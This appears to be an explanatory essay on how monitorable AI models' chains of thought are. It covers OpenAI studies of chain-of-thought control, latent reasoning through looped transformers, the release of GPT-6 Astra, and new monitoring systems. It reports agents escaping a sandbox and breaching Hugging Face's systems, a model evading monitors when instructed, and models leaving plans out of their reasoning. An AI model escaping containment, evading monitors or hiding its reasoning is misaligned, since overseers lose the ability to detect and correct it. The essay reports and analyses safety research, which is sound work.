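*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, reported a more encouraging result. Korbak, Baker and two colleagues tested whether models could change how they reasoned on request. They added an instruction, such as to reason only in lowercase letters, to each of more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks. A model that can't leave a word out of its reasoning when asked will probably also struggle to leave out a plan.

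The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes one failure. Researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR", a logical operation. The model used the word, wrote "Oops", and then used it four more times.

OpenAI tested 13 models and reported success rates from 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder reports a higher maximum of 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI may have excluded from its range because the model was no longer current. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points. Longer reasoning lowered the scores, and so did reinforcement learning, which cut one small open model's score by more than a factor of ten.

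The researchers acknowledged that following a harmless instruction isn't the same as hiding a bad intention, and that they didn't know why control was so poor. They proposed the test as an early warning, and OpenAI promised to report scores for its future frontier models.

The warning came that September with GPT-6 Astra. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the scores for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

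| Model | Followed instructions about its chain |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These chains are fairly short, so the scores aren't directly comparable with March's overall range, but the rise from one model to the next is large. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, but saw no sign that it hid messages in innocent-looking text. AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving things out of their reasoning, but have trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

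*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November OpenAI study by Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and others, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its chain. In March, however, reinforcement learning had reduced control in the small open model. The effect evidently depends on the model or the training, so developers can't count on more reinforcement learning to limit that control.

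### More computation and less text

A model can also become harder to monitor because it needs to write out less of its reasoning. AISI tested this by having models answer maths problems without showing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that AISI estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before managed problems that would take about six minutes.

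This weakens the argument that models have to think in text, though many dangerous projects would still take far longer than 40 minutes of thought. The more reasoning a model can do internally, the fewer plans it has to write down. Wang and colleagues found that models that are better at predicting text, which is what pre-training teaches, also reason better without a chain of thought. A company would therefore have to either avoid this effect altogether by giving up some general ability or find another way to offset it.

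Some architectural changes have the same effect. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends each token through some of its layers several times. If a model has *L* layers and runs all of them *R* times, each token gets *L* × *R* stages of computation instead of *L*, and the extra stages produce no text. This is a form of latent reasoning, the alternative that safety researchers had feared since before the position paper.

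Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy OpenAI and go further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. They did not necessarily think the loops made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had predicted in 2024 that companies would move in this direction, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, warning him that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

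A company that avoids loops on its own may lose customers to one that uses them. A shared standard would remove that advantage by binding every company. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) makes a legal case for limits, arguing that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that gains in capability must not reduce scrutiny.

### Monitoring after the Hugging Face incident

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by monitoring much more of its models' tool use.

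NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system in which small classifiers, called activation probes, look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, while a second model reads the agent's reasoning and tool use. If the second model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, Help Net Security reports. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity.

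OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test favored the system, since OpenAI had expanded it with this incident in mind. Better evidence comes from September, when the system flagged a model in training within 15 minutes of it reaching the live internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither result shows how much the chain of thought contributed, because the system also used the model's actions and internal activity.

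Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also rely on reading their agents' reasoning, and that they and OpenAI consider this method fragile. Outside reviewers found gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring. After reviewing Anthropic's August risk report, METR concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards.

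### A licence to proceed or a constraint on training

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it also reported that Astra was better aligned. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This result is hard to interpret, because a model that reveals less may also give a monitor less to flag. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests. OpenAI said it needed ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

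Three days later, Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, but wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He attributed this to models getting better at reasoning without text and at controlling their chains of thought, and to agents now mixing reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. A critic on LessWrong wrote in *Astra is hard to monitor* that his two statements were frightening together.

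There is good evidence that monitoring helped OpenAI proceed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it behaved unexpectedly. OpenAI then improved the model's alignment, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, and restored limited access. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it secured its systems and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In a later policy statement, OpenAI wrote that safety "is what allows progress to go further".

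In each case, monitoring was only one of the safeguards, and reading the chain of thought was only part of the monitoring. OpenAI might have resumed without readable reasoning by using stronger sandboxes and checks on its models' actions. To show that readable reasoning made the difference, OpenAI's decision-makers would have to say they would have stayed paused without it, and they have not said so publicly.

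The constraint on training methods is older. Pachocki writes that OpenAI understood the potential of monitoring while it was developing reasoning models, and that it hid o1's chain of thought mainly to avoid pressure to train it, and secondarily to prevent copying. This is a firsthand account by a senior decision-maker, but he gave it two years later and had a stake in the answer. OpenAI says it has tried to follow the same rule ever since, but both it and Anthropic have accidentally let graders see chains of thought during some training.

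On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that recommended to other developers the rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also recommended live monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. It proposed to justify frontier training with safety cases, but called them an "aspirational north star" because it couldn't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Wang and colleagues call monitorability "a core pillar" of these safety cases, so a decline in monitorability should make it harder for OpenAI to justify further training.

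By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said that a model needs a safety review before each new stage, and that it had paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its standards. It acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases, but said they give it "greater confidence to safely move forward".

Concern for monitorability has limited how OpenAI trains its models more than which models it releases. The company ruled out rewarding acceptable thoughts, expanded its monitoring and accepted delays. But it also adopted an architecture that can move reasoning out of the text. It released Astra after measuring what its system card called a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported. The position paper had suggested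 returning to an earlier version of a model in such cases, or weighing the loss against other gains. OpenAI pointed to better alignment and wider monitoring. Its safety overview doesn't give a level of monitorability at which the company would have held Astra back.

In December 2026, AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected. Wang and colleagues also expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Pachocki thinks AI progress will increasingly depend on how much confidence developers have in their monitoring. If OpenAI acts on that view, it will have to find other evidence that its models are safe, or train them more slowly.
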